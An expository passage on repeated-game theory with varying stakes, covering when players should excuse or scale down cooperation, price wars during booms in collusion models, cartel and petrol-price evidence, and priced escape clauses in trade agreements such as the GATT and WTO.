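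Li and Powell prove that for an agreement to hold in every state, each player's future loss from breaking it must exceed the largest gain, however many identical games the players link. But if players may break it in a small fraction of cases and they link enough independent games, the future loss only has to exceed the average gain. For random stakes this condition is g < δ/(1−δ), so the discount factor only has to be above 0.5, as when all stakes are equal. With a hundred linked copies of the two-stake game, players at δ = 0.6 would have to excuse defection in fewer than 3% of rounds.

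The proof relies on the law of large numbers, so the shocks must be largely independent. If one crisis raises the stakes of every game together, the temptation grows as fast as the future loss as more games are linked, and linking them achieves nothing. If even the average gain exceeds the future loss, no number of games is enough. This half of the theorem holds whether or not the shocks are independent.

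### Cooperation within a range, without punishment

Eshel and Weinshall found a similar pattern, cooperation in some dilemmas and not in others, using a different model, which Wakeley and Nowak (2019) describe in *A two-player iterated survival game*. The payoffs are probabilities of surviving the round. They are drawn at random each round from a distribution the players know, and another round follows with a fixed probability. If one player dies, the other may have to go on alone.

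In such a game, a player has a reason to help even without a threat. In a later version of the model, Eshel, Weinshall and Sansone (1994) ask how much risk a selfish individual should take to save the life of an equally selfish, unrelated friend. They conclude that evolution favours moderate altruism, because a friend who survives may cooperate again when it is in the friend's own interest. They argue that this explains how gratitude could evolve, whereas other accounts assume it from the start.

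A small calculation shows why the altruism is only moderate. Suppose each of two players survives a round with probability 0.9, and one of them can guarantee the other's survival by taking an additional risk r. A survivor values a future with the partner at 1 and a future alone at 0.5. The player's expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.855 without helping and 0.9 − r with helping, so helping is worthwhile as long as r is no more than 4.5 percentage points. If a future alone were worth 0.9, the limit would be 0.9 percentage points.

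This limit resembles an upper cutoff, but the players need not agree on it, and neither punishes the other for refusing a greater risk. It also explains why Eshel and Weinshall found some cooperation in every equilibrium. In games where only punishment sustains cooperation, a partner who will never cooperate is worth nothing.

In later work on survival games, too, much depends on the fate of the survivor. Wakeley and Nowak study individuals who always cooperate or always defect. They find that if two cooperators together are more likely to survive a round than any other pair or any lone individual, evolution favours cooperation once the game is long enough, even when each round is a prisoner's dilemma. If pairs start out worse off than loners, a longer game can worsen the prospects for cooperation.

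In *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, Salagnac and Wakeley (2021) let players switch from cooperation to defection at some point in a game of known length. When a lone player's prospects are bleak enough, the best plan against a steady cooperator is to defect only in a limited number of final rounds, and that number does not grow with the length of the game. Backward induction would instead suggest defecting from the first round.

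All these results require that a player is better off when the partner survives. That is plausible for two animals facing a predator or allies in a war. It is usually false for two firms that share a market, since each would gain from the other's bankruptcy. Such rivals cooperate only under threat of punishment, so they also need a rule for when to punish.

### The case for punishing every defection

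Someone who prefers the strict rule could object that these calculations assume away the main difficulty, which is agreeing on k. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2023), in *Building an Equilibrium*, call the question of whether the parties share an understanding of their promises to each other the clarity problem. The strict rule needs no interpretation, because every defection is a violation. With a cutoff, one player may judge a stake to be just above it and defect, while the other judges the stake to be just below it and cooperates. The second player loses ls, sees a violation and ends cooperation forever.

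The cutoff may also drift downward, a problem that a rule without exceptions avoids because it has no cutoff to argue over. Whenever a stake falls just below the cutoff, a player who wants to defect has a reason to argue for lowering it. If the partner agrees, the next argument will be over a slightly smaller stake. Each concession also reduces the value of future cooperation, which gives both players a sound reason to lower the cutoff again.

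Some evidence suggests that simple cooperative rules do well in changing conditions. Eriksson and Lindgren simulated the evolution of strategies in a repeated game with random payoffs that both players can observe. The cooperative strategy that usually emerged chooses an action that allows the highest joint payoff in every round, with no exception for rounds in which defecting would give the player much more. But players need such exceptions only if the temptation to defect can exceed the value of future cooperation, and the result does not show that the strategy would survive stakes that high.

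We can use the calculations above to test how serious disputes and drift would have to be to make the cutoff worse than the strict rule, starting with disputes. In the two-stake game, suppose every large round would start a quarrel that ended cooperation for good. Apart from what the players win or lose in the disputed round, their relationship would then be worth 6.55, the same as under the strict rule. The cutoff is worse only if they also quarrel over ordinary rounds, and few people would mistake a stake of 1 for a stake of 20.

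When stakes vary continuously, players have more room to disagree honestly about whether a stake exceeds the cutoff. For Pareto stakes with an exponent of 2 at δ = 0.9, a stake falls within 10% of the cutoff about once in 700 rounds. Under the strict rule, a stake too large to sustain cooperation ends the relationship about once in 270 rounds. The players would therefore do better with the cutoff even if every borderline round led to a permanent breach. This assumes that both can observe the stake and judge it to within about 10%. If only one player can see it, that player can invent excuses, so the players need some way to penalize excuses.

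Drift is a more serious concern, but how much it matters depends on how much the excuse was worth. In the two-stake game, the players could wrongly excuse defection in three in ten ordinary rounds and still do slightly better than under the strict rule. With the Pareto stakes, the cutoff could slip from 16.9 to about 11 before the strict rule would have been better. With exponential stakes at δ = 0.9, a slip from 9 to 8.2 is enough to cancel the benefit, since the excuse added almost nothing. Patient players whose stakes have a thin tail therefore have little reason to risk drift by allowing the excuse.

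The strict rule has its greatest advantage when players are patient enough to cooperate in every round. At δ = 0.95, the players in the two-stake game can cooperate even at a stake of 20, and the relationship is worth 39, compared with 19 if they excuse large rounds. If an adviser has to write the rule without knowing whether δ is 0.9 or 0.95, the strict rule is safer, because excusing large rounds unnecessarily could lose 20, while failing to excuse them when necessary would lose only about 3.

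When players are not patient enough to cooperate at the highest stakes, the rule of punishing every defection is less clear in practice than on paper. Sooner or later a large round comes, both players defect, and the rule requires them to end a relationship that both would like to continue. They may well agree to forget the defections, which is the renegotiation problem that Farrell and Maskin analysed. They have then adopted an upper cutoff without settling where it lies. Players who fix the cutoff in advance are tempted to forgive only after a defection below it, where the threat of punishment is enough to deter defection. As long as they read the stakes alike, neither has a reason to defect there.

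## Cooperating less instead of not at all

Under both the strict rule and the upper cutoff, players cooperate fully or not at all, so in the two-stake game at δ = 0.9 they don't cooperate in large rounds. If they cooperated at three quarters of full strength in those rounds, a defector would gain 15 instead of 20 and lose future cooperation worth 15.3, which is just enough to deter defection. Economists first worked this out for firms that collude on price, where cooperating less means charging less.

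### Why colluding firms cut prices in booms

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study N identical firms that make the same product at a constant cost per unit. Demand varies randomly and independently from period to period. In each period, all firms observe demand and then set their prices simultaneously. Buyers go to the firm with the lowest price, or divide equally among firms that tie for it. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, all firms use the grim trigger again, pricing at cost and earning no profit from then on.

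Suppose the firms charge the monopoly price and each earns a profit of Π. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and earns almost NΠ, so it gains (N − 1)Π. Let K be the discounted value to one firm of future collusion. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

(N − 1)Π ≤ K, that is, when Π ≤ K/(N − 1).

As with independent random stakes, the future loss K is the same in every period, but Π rises with demand. In a weak period the firms can charge the monopoly price. In a boom, when Π exceeds K/(N − 1), they lower the price until each earns exactly K/(N − 1) and nobody gains by undercutting. The best collusive profit per firm is therefore the smaller of the monopoly share Π and K/(N − 1). That profit in turn determines what future collusion is worth:

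K = δ/(1−δ) × E[min(Π, K/(N − 1))],

where E stands for the average over all levels of demand. When demand can be arbitrarily weak, this has a positive solution only if N is below 1/(1−δ), so at δ = 0.9 fewer than ten firms can collude.

Once demand is strong enough for the limit to bind, profit per firm stays constant, so the price has to fall as demand grows further. Rotemberg and Saloner call this a price war, though no firm undercuts another or is punished.

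A two-firm version in Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, gives an exact formula for the boom price. Production is free, and buyers will pay any price up to 1. They want H units in a boom, which has probability w, and L units otherwise. If δ is high enough, the firms charge 1 in every period, and if δ is below one half they cannot collude at all. In between, they charge 1 in ordinary periods and

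p = δ(1−w)L / (H[1 − δ(1+w)])

in booms. Let L be 1, H be 20 and w be 0.05, as in the two-stake game. The firms can then charge the full price in booms only if δ is at least 0.91, the same figure as before, because a firm that undercuts a single rival doubles its profit, which is a temptation of 1. At δ = 0.9 the boom price is 0.78, and at δ = 0.6 it is 0.08.

An outright fall in price depends on a firm being able to take the whole market. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner give an example in which costs rise with output. As demand grows, the price rises, then falls, then rises again when demand is highest, because a cheating firm would not want to serve every customer at that point. In their linear example where firms choose quantities instead of prices, the price rises throughout,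 but by less than the monopoly price once demand is strong.

They also consider firms that can only collude fully or compete fully. Those firms have an all-or-nothing cutoff like the one in the previous section, and they earn less and collude at fewer levels of demand than firms that can collude partially.

### Divisible cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The same idea carries over to the prisoner's dilemma if players can choose how much to cooperate. In a round with stake s, they can agree on any level x between 0 and s. Each gets x if both keep to the agreement, and a player who defects gains an extra gx. Lowering x reduces the benefit of cooperating and the temptation to defect in the same proportion.

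Defection doesn't pay as long as gx is no greater than the continuation value V. Since V is the same in every round, so is the highest level the players can sustain, which we can call k. They cooperate fully when the stake is k or less and at level k when it is higher. Each then expects E[min(s, k)] per round, and k solves

gk = δE[min(s, k)]/(1−δ).

This is Rotemberg and Saloner's equation with g in place of N − 1. In the two-stake game at δ = 0.9, k is 15.5, so the players cooperate at 78% of full strength in large rounds. The relationship is worth 17.3 to each of them, compared with 9.5 if they excuse defection in large rounds.

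The difference is bigger when players are less patient. With exponential stakes and g = 1, an all-or-nothing cutoff requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.77. If cooperation is divisible, the condition is k = δ(1 − e^(−k))/(1−δ), which has a positive solution for any δ above 0.5. At δ = 0.6, k is about 0.87 and the players collect 58% of the possible value. At δ = 0.55, they collect about a third.

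Cooperation declines gradually here instead of collapsing because large rounds always count toward the value of future cooperation. Lowering k makes large rounds worth less but doesn't affect small ones, so the value of future cooperation always falls more slowly than the temptation to defect. When k is very small, nearly every stake exceeds it, so each round is worth about k and the condition becomes g < δ/(1−δ), the same as for fixed stakes. Some cooperation is therefore possible whenever it would be possible with fixed stakes, however much the stakes vary.

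The table gives each player's expected total payoff before the first stake appears, with g = 1 throughout.

| Stakes | δ | Highest level k | Value with scaling down | Value with all-or-nothing cutoff | Value if cooperation never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 20 (5% of rounds) | 0.90 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
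| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 0.70 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Pareto, minimum 1/3, exponent 1.5 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

Heavy-tailed stakes still cause large losses. In the last row, the players lose 14% of the possible value, because a cap of 7.8 captures only a small part of a stake of 500. That is less than the 22% they lose with the all-or-nothing cutoff.

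Scaling down also makes honest disagreements about the stake less dangerous than under an all-or-nothing cutoff. With k defined as in the two-stake game, the agreed level is k whether the stake is 25 or 30. If one player puts the stake just below k and the other just above, their levels differ only a little. Under a strict rule, that difference would still be a violation, so the players need to tolerate small shortfalls.

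### Which commitments can be scaled down

Players can cooperate partially on prices, tariffs, fishing quotas, emission cuts and contributions to a joint budget. States that cannot hold each other to halving their catch in a year of famine may still manage to cut it by a fifth. Other commitments, such as keeping a secret or not testing a nuclear weapon, are all or nothing, so the choice is still between cooperating and excusing defection. Tossing a coin to decide whether to cooperate in a large round doesn't help, because the players face the full temptation to defect whenever the coin lands on cooperation.

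Sometimes players can divide a large commitment over time. A supplier can ship a large order in batches and wait for payment after each one, and two states can dismantle their missiles in stages, with inspections in between. A player who defects then gains from only one stage, and loses the remaining stages as well as the later relationship.

Scaling down a commitment may eliminate its benefit instead of just reducing it. If two states that share a river each build their half of a dike to half the planned height, both save half the cost, but the dike may be useless in a flood. Each state would still have some temptation to defect, because it could save the remaining cost by not building at all.

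Partial cooperation can also preserve more of the gain relative to the temptation than the formula assumes. For example, suppose two firms choose how much to produce, with no costs and a price that falls in a straight line as output rises. If they cut output only halfway from the competitive equilibrium to the collusive level, they keep three quarters of the extra profit from collusion, but the temptation to cheat falls to a quarter of its level under full collusion. With much smaller cuts, the temptation is tiny relative to the extra profit, so even very impatient firms can sustain some cooperation.

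### When today's stake affects tomorrow's

So far, each round's stake has been independent of the last. As the example of the manager and the team suggested, cooperation in a large round is easier when another is likely to follow. If large rounds in the two-stake game still make up one round in 20, but each is followed by another with probability one half, then at δ = 0.9 the future after a large round is worth about 31 instead of 17.55. The players can then cooperate fully at a stake of 20. If two large rounds never came in a row, the future after a large round would be worth only 16.7.

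*Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms* (Kandori, 1991) shows that prices still move against demand, as in Rotemberg and Saloner, under some correlation in demand over time if the discount factor δ and the number of firms N satisfy a certain relationship. The blog post *Kandori (1991)* (yyasuda, 2005) describes two cases. In the first, δ is barely above (N−1)/N, the minimum for any collusion, so the firms can sustain only the monopoly profit of the worst demand state, and they earn that amount in every state. Every future period is then worth the same, so it doesn't matter how demand is correlated. In the second, δ approaches 1 while (1−δ)N stays constant, so the firms become both very patient and very numerous. Their future profits then depend almost entirely on the long-run average of demand rather than its current level.

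Outside such cases, whether demand is rising or falling can matter more than how high it is. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) replaces random demand with a regular cycle that every firm can foresee. A firm gains most from cheating at the peak, but collusion is hardest during the decline, when a cheating firm gives up little because profits will be low for the next few periods. At the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

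This can happen, for example, when the stakes repeat the cycle 4, 9, 10, 9, with g = 1 and δ = 0.57. If the players always cooperate fully, the future is worth 11.5 in the round where the stake rises to 9, 10.2 at the peak of 10, and only 8.95 in the round where the stake falls back to 9. The players can therefore cooperate fully at the peak but not in the next round, even though the temptation is smaller then.

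This seems to contradict Rotemberg and Saloner, who find that collusion is harder in booms, because the two models use "boom" differently, as Fabra (2003) points out in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*. When shocks are independent, firms expect demand to fall after a period of very high demand. In both models, collusion is fragile when current demand is high compared with expected future demand. Rotemberg and Saloner themselves wrote that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those future profits might be enough to keep them colluding in a boom.

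In *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (1997), Bagwell and Staiger let the growth rate of demand switch at random between fast and slow. Collusive prices are the same or higher in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and the same or lower if it tends to reverse. The model also allows brief shocks to demand, and Bagwell and Staiger reinterpret the earlier price wars as responses to these shocks. *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018) adds that output commonly keeps rising for a while after a shock, then falls back. The same theory then predicts high mark-ups over cost for as long as firms expect growth.

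The value of future cooperation can also fall without any change in demand. According to *Cyclical Markups*, higher rates of return or pessimism about the future make firms worry less about later punishment. Higher rates of return lower δ and pessimism lowers the expected stakes, while the present temptation to defect stays the same.

All of this assumes that a punished firm earns nothing. Fabra shows that limited capacity can reverse the result. If rivals cannot serve the whole market in a boom, a firm they are punishing still makes good money, so the threat of punishment is weak just when demand is growing. When capacity is tight enough, collusion is hardest in the upswing. In *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006), firms choose their capacity first. When capacity is expensive, they build little, and for the same current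 demand they generally charge less when demand is growing. Anyone applying these models outside markets therefore needs to know what a defector would still earn after cooperation ends, and whether that changes with the stakes.

### Evidence from cartels and prices

Before Rotemberg and Saloner, many economists believed that price wars break out in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner looked for evidence in several industries, starting with the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, had used weekly data to test whether the railroads switched between collusion and competition. Rotemberg and Saloner compared Porter's yearly index of cartel breakdown with measures of demand. The harvest figures below are rescaled so that 1885 is 100.

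| Year | Index of breakdown | Rail shipments (million bushels) | Share going by rail | Days lakes closed, April to December | US grain harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 22% | 35 | 90 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 50% | 69 | 68 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 14% | 35 | 90 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 27% | 58 | 87 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 34% | 58 | 99 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 49% | 61 | 100 |
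| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 17% | 50 | 94 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years in which the railroads carried the most grain. Low prices could have attracted that traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at two influences on demand that the railroads did not control, ice on the Great Lakes and the size of the harvest. Ice stopped the competing ships for longest in 1881 and 1885. It stopped them for as long in 1883 as in 1884, but the 1883 harvest was 12% smaller than the 1884 harvest, which could explain why a price war broke out only in the second of those years. The harvest does not explain the 1881 price war, though, because that year's harvest was the smallest of the seven years.

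Later work on the same cartel mostly favours a different cause. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested the earlier explanation against the theory that unseen drops in demand set off price wars, and found some support for the latter. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, added grain prices from Chicago and New York to the 328 weeks of railroad data. They found that unexpected shocks in the grain market, not predictable swings in demand, triggered the breakdowns. They also note that New York merchants stored grain shipped cheaply by water in summer, so ships competed with the railroads even in winter, which makes the number of icy days a doubtful measure of demand.

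Their results do support Haltiwanger and Harrington for the weeks when the cartel held together. At the same level of demand, the railroads charged a lower mark-up when demand was in prolonged decline than when it was heading into a prolonged rise. Predictable changes in demand may have affected how much the railroads cooperated, while unexpected changes determined whether they cooperated at all.

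For cars, Rotemberg and Saloner rely on Bresnahan's study of 1954 to 1956. American car production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the year after. A model of competitive pricing fits 1955, when the economy grew by 7%, and a model of collusion fits 1954 and 1956, when the economy was sluggish. This evidence covers only one boom in one industry. As with the railroad price wars, it also looks more like firms stopped colluding than like they colluded less, so it fits the all-or-nothing version of the theory better than the version with gradual price cuts.

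Cement prices changed more gradually. In yearly data from 1947 to 1981, Rotemberg and Saloner found that the price of cement relative to other prices tended to fall when the economy grew faster, although economists had cited cement as an industry where cartels broke up in recessions. When economic growth was one percentage point higher, cement price growth tended to be 0.4 to 0.9 points lower, depending on the comparison. The two acknowledge that their regressions leave out other influences, such as the industry's capacity. *Oligopolistic pricing over the deterministic market demand cycle* (Sukharomana, 1998) examined regional cement markets from 1974 to 1989. The pattern of prices supported tacit collusion, but profits in some markets peaked before demand did, which weakened the case.

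Comparisons across industries are mixed too. Rotemberg and Saloner checked whether wages rose relative to product prices when employment rose in 20 manufacturing industries, which would suggest that firms were cutting margins in good times. This happened in seven of the ten more concentrated industries and in three of the ten less concentrated ones. With so few industries, chance could produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Prices in high-margin industries did move more strongly against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict, but firms that are slow to adjust prices could produce a similar pattern.

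Petrol stations provide a cleaner test, because researchers can compare months with similar current demand but different prospects for the next month. In *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Borenstein and Shepard (1996) followed prices and sales in 43 American cities over 72 months. With current demand and costs held constant, retail margins were higher when stations could expect more demand next month, and lower when they could expect higher costs. In their 1993 working paper, which covered 59 cities, a 10% rise in expected demand was associated with a margin about 3.7% higher, and a 10% rise in next month's wholesale price with a margin about 3.7% lower. Stations managing their stocks of fuel would not have produced this pattern. The finding supports the claim that an expected decline weakens cooperation, and suggests that sellers respond by cooperating somewhat less rather than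 not at all.

Petrol stations post their prices on large signs, so rivals can follow one another without much discussion. In other markets, agreeing on a new price may be harder than sticking to it. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed studies of many cartels and found that cheating breaks them up only occasionally. New competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions change are bigger threats, and bargaining over those adjustments often leads to price wars. Cartels organised flexibly enough to handle such changes were more likely to survive. The survey covers only cartels that were discovered or operated legally, which may differ from the rest.

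## Excuses that cannot be checked, and what to charge for them

Firms that agree to lower their prices in a boom can all see the boom. But an agreement to excuse defection in emergencies is harder to sustain when only the tempted player knows how great the temptation is, because that player can claim an emergency in every round.

When one stake multiplies everybody's payoffs, lies of this kind are soon found out, because a player who cooperated alone loses ls and can work out s from the loss. They are harder to detect when one player's temptation varies separately from anything the partner experiences. For example, a government can see that another country has raised its steel tariff, but it can't measure how hard the steelmakers were pressing that country's ministers.

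### A small case

Suppose two players promise to keep an agreement in every round. A player who breaks the promise gains an amount we call their need, and the partner loses 3. Each player's need is 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The two needs are independent, and neither player can see the other's.

Defecting lowers the players' combined payoff by 2 when the defector's need is 1, but raises it by 2 when the need is 5. So before they know their needs, both players would like to excuse defection at a need of 5. Each expects to gain 1.6 per round over permanent mutual defection if neither ever defects, and 1.8 if each defects only at a need of 5.

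If the excuse is free, a player with a need of 1 will claim a need of 5. Both players then defect in every round, and the agreement gains them nothing. The standard remedy is to charge for the excuse. At any price between 1 and 5, a player with a need of 1 is better off keeping the promise, while a player with a need of 5 is better off paying to defect.

Here players excuse defection at a need of 5 because it does more good than harm, and they would want to excuse it even if they could deter it. The reason for the upper cutoff was different. In the two-stake game, players excused defection at a stake of 20 because no threat could deter it.

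When all payoffs scale together, only the first reason can apply. A lone defector gains gs and reduces the partner's payoff by (1 + l)s. If mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, g is less than 1 + l, so the harm exceeds the gain at every stake. If using the excuse carried a penalty equal to the harm, no player would be tempted to use it.

When a player's need varies separately from the partner's loss, a charge equal to that loss leads the player to defect exactly when the need exceeds the loss. In the example, that charge is 3. A player with a need of 4 would accept it and defect, while a player with a need of 2 would cooperate, which is what both players would have wanted beforehand. A charge of 1.5 would be too low to deter the player with a need of 2, and a charge of 4.5 would deter even the player with a need of 4.

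The table shows what the relationship is worth to each player when a need can only be 1 or 5. A price is wasted if the defector loses it and nobody receives it.

| Excuse | Value at δ = 0.7 | Value at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 |
| None allowed | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Price of 1, wasted | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Price of 3, wasted | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Price of 3, paid to the partner | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Price of 4.5, paid to the partner | 4.2 | 9.0 |

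At δ = 0.7, future cooperation without an excuse is worth less than 5 to a player, so the first need of 5 ends the relationship. Allowing an excuse at a price of 4.5 doesn't help, because future cooperation is then worth only 4.2 and the player would rather break the agreement than pay. At δ = 0.8, the players can keep every promise. They still gain from an excuse if the partner receives the price, but if the price is 3 and nobody receives it, they are worse off than with no excuse.

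### A tariff agreement with a paid exit

The best-known model of such a price is in Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell the same good in both markets. A tariff raises the home firm's profits and lowers the foreign firm's. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and its firm's profits, and the weight it puts on profits changes randomly each period with the firm's political influence. Each government knows its own current weight but not the other's.

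Tariffs in this model form a prisoner's dilemma. Without an escape clause, the condition for cooperating in every period is δ > B/(G + B), where B is the most a government could ever gain in one period by raising its tariff while the other keeps to the agreement, and G is the average gain per period from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. This is the condition for random stakes, with B in place of g · s_max and G in place of μ. If it fails, political pressure eventually ends the agreement.

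Rosendorff and Milner then add an escape clause, which lets a government raise its tariff for one period if it visibly pays a fixed cost. In the next period it returns to the agreement with its reputation intact. The other government accepts this because it may want to do the same later. It gets no compensation in the model, where the cost is a loss to the government that pays it and is not transferred.

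A government keeps its tariff low when the gain from raising it is smaller than the cost of using the escape clause. When the gain is larger, the government pays that cost and raises its tariff, as long as the cost is below a ceiling. At the ceiling, the government is indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and defecting without paying, which would end the agreement forever.

If the cost of using the escape clause is very low, governments use it so often that they rarely keep their tariffs down. Raising the cost makes escapes rarer, but above the ceiling no government uses the clause, and the first severe shock destroys the agreement as if it had no such clause. Governments that negotiate before they know what pressures they will face therefore choose a cost in between. Since they could always set the cost so high that nobody would use the clause, the best agreement with an escape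 clause is at least as good for both governments as the best one without.

A government pays without being forced because losing the agreement would be worse for it, so an international institution only has to check the payment and report it to the other members.

Rosendorff and Milner also conclude that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, but they count a government that pays to escape as cooperating. Very impatient governments will pay only a very low price, and at that price they will escape nearly all the time. In the small case above, a price below 1 deters nobody, and players will pay a wasted price of 1 only if δ is at least 0.37. If δ is lower, an escape clause can preserve the agreement but doesn't make anyone keep a promise.

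Their argument that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach is more convincing. James Fearon had pointed out that the longer an agreement will last, the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms. If either side can later escape for a while, the terms matter less and there is less reason to hold out. The two countries in the model are identical, though. In practice they would also have to bargain over the penalty for escaping, since a government that gives in easily to lobbies wants a low penalty and one that can resist them wants a high one.

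### Lies and open breaches

In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005), governments also know only their own political pressure, but they can set tariffs at any level. They can cheat in two ways. A government can set a tariff that the agreement never allows, which everyone recognises as a breach, or it can set a tariff that the agreement allows only under strong pressure when it is actually under little. The threat of ending cooperation deters the first kind of cheating if governments are patient, but it can't deter the second, because other governments can't tell that the pressure is weak.

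The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), mostly capped tariffs instead of fixing their exact levels. Bagwell and Staiger show why governments with private information prefer caps. A government that faces little pressure will choose a tariff below the cap, which its trading partner welcomes.

Bagwell and Staiger prove that adding a second, higher cap for emergencies achieves nothing if governments can use it without giving anything up. Every government that finds the lower cap too tight will claim an emergency, and the lower cap doesn't constrain the others anyway, so only the higher cap matters.

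They consider three ways to make the claim costly. One is to require a government that claims an emergency to charge exactly the higher tariff. A government under moderate pressure might not want a tariff that high, and so stay under the ordinary cap. Another is to make the government pay its trading partner an amount that rises with the tariff. If governments are patient enough, they can then set the tariff that maximises their joint welfare in every period, whatever the pressure.

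The remaining option is a waiting period. A government that can't reuse the escape clause for a while will hesitate to waste it on a minor difficulty. In the small case at δ = 0.8, suppose that the excuse requires no payment but can't be used again for five rounds. Losing the excuse for that long lowers the player's payoff by about 1.06, just enough to discourage a false claim at a need of 1. Four rounds would be too few. With the five-round wait, the relationship is worth 8.8, nearly as much as with payments to the partner.

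At δ = 0.7 the waiting period fails, because a player who has a need of 5 during the wait will break the agreement. Bagwell and Staiger's result for waiting periods also requires patient governments. They prove that the rule is an improvement when all levels of pressure within a range are equally likely and the emergency cap is only slightly above the ordinary one.

### Damages, consent and proof

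Lawyers have studied the same choice in contracts. Under a liability rule, a party may break a promise without the other's consent if it pays damages, while under a property rule it needs the other's consent and must pay whatever the other demands. The liability rule allows efficient breach, which means breaking a promise because keeping it would cost more than it is worth to everyone concerned.

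Damages equal to the harm would be ideal if governments could pay them in cash. But countries usually compensate each other through changes in tariffs, and a country that retaliates with a tariff also hurts its own consumers. Beshkar (2016), in *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements*, concludes that the best remedy is then the smallest that prevents unjustified breaches, which is less than the full harm. A property rule, which requires the injured country's consent, leads to too much retaliation because that country won't consent for less than full compensation.

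The table above shows the same effect, since a wasted price of 1 leaves the players better off than a wasted price of 3. With only two levels of need, the lower price has no disadvantage. If some players had a need of 2, the lower price would also allow defections that do more harm than good, so the players would have to weigh that harm against the extra waste of a higher price.

Beshkar's model includes an arbitrator who gets an imperfect signal of the pressure on a government and limits the damages accordingly. Even under the best design, governments in the model sometimes defy the arbitrator. According to a 2007 count that Beshkar cites, defending governments allegedly failed to comply immediately in about one in five WTO cases with a final ruling.

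If someone can establish the truth at a reasonable cost, players can demand proof instead of a payment. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) studies an agreement in which governments may choose any tariff below a cap, and may exceed the cap only after a costly investigation confirms that they are under strong pressure. The government may then charge the tariff that is best for both countries together, without paying the other country.

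The best agreement allows such investigations less often than the importing government would like, because that government ignores the harm to foreigners. In the small case, a player with a need of 5 would give up as much as 5 to prove it. But the defection adds only 2 to the combined payoff, so the investigation is worthwhile only if it reduces that payoff by less than 2. Beshkar and Bond compare this with the WTO's requirement that an industry have suffered "serious" injury before a government can protect it.

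They also find that cheaper investigations lead to lower caps. If governments can easily prove a real emergency, they need less freedom to raise tariffs without proof.

### When it is better to allow no exceptions

Sometimes an excuse would be useful, but separating honest claims from false ones does more harm than the excuse does good. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, show this for firms that collude on price. Each period, every firm privately learns its own production cost, which varies at random. All firms can see the prices the others charge.

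The firms would earn most if the one with the lowest costs served all the buyers at a high price. For this to happen, a firm with low costs would have to charge slightly less than the rest. But a firm with high costs could do the same to win more sales. To discourage this, the firms would have to either make the low price so low that only a firm with low costs would want to charge it, or sometimes start a price war after someone had charged it, and both would reduce their profits.

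Athey and colleagues look for the best scheme in which all firms share any punishment equally. Schemes in which a firm's price always reveals its cost are no more profitable than ordinary competition. If the firms are patient, and costs follow one of a broad class of distributions, they do best by ignoring their costs and always charging the highest price buyers will pay. Production is then more expensive than it needs to be, but any other price is clearly a breach.

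Impatient firms can't sustain this, because a firm with unusually low costs gains more from undercutting than it loses when future collusion ends. The best scheme may then let such a firm cut its price without retaliation, which Athey and colleagues call an escape clause. If demand also varies and everyone can see it, these permitted price cuts may occur only when demand is high, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of booms.

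So patient firms refuse even exceptions that would do more good than harm, because it costs too much to tell which claims are true, while impatient firms grant exceptions because they have to. The same can happen in the small case. If the ordinary need were 2.5 instead of 1, a wasted price would have to be at least 2.5 to deter false claims, which is more than the 2 that a worthwhile defection adds. Players patient enough to keep every promise would then be better off without the excuse.

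Firms can avoid some of this waste if they treat each other unequally. Athey and Bagwell (2001) showed that when costs can be only high or low, sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as if they knew each other's costs. A firm that admits to high costs sells less now and gets a larger market share later. An earlier version of the rigidity paper, Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (1998), describes a simpler scheme in which each firm may charge the low price only once every two periods, so a firm with high costs today prefers to save its turn. This works like Bagwell and Staiger's waiting period, and someone must keep track of which firms have used the low price.

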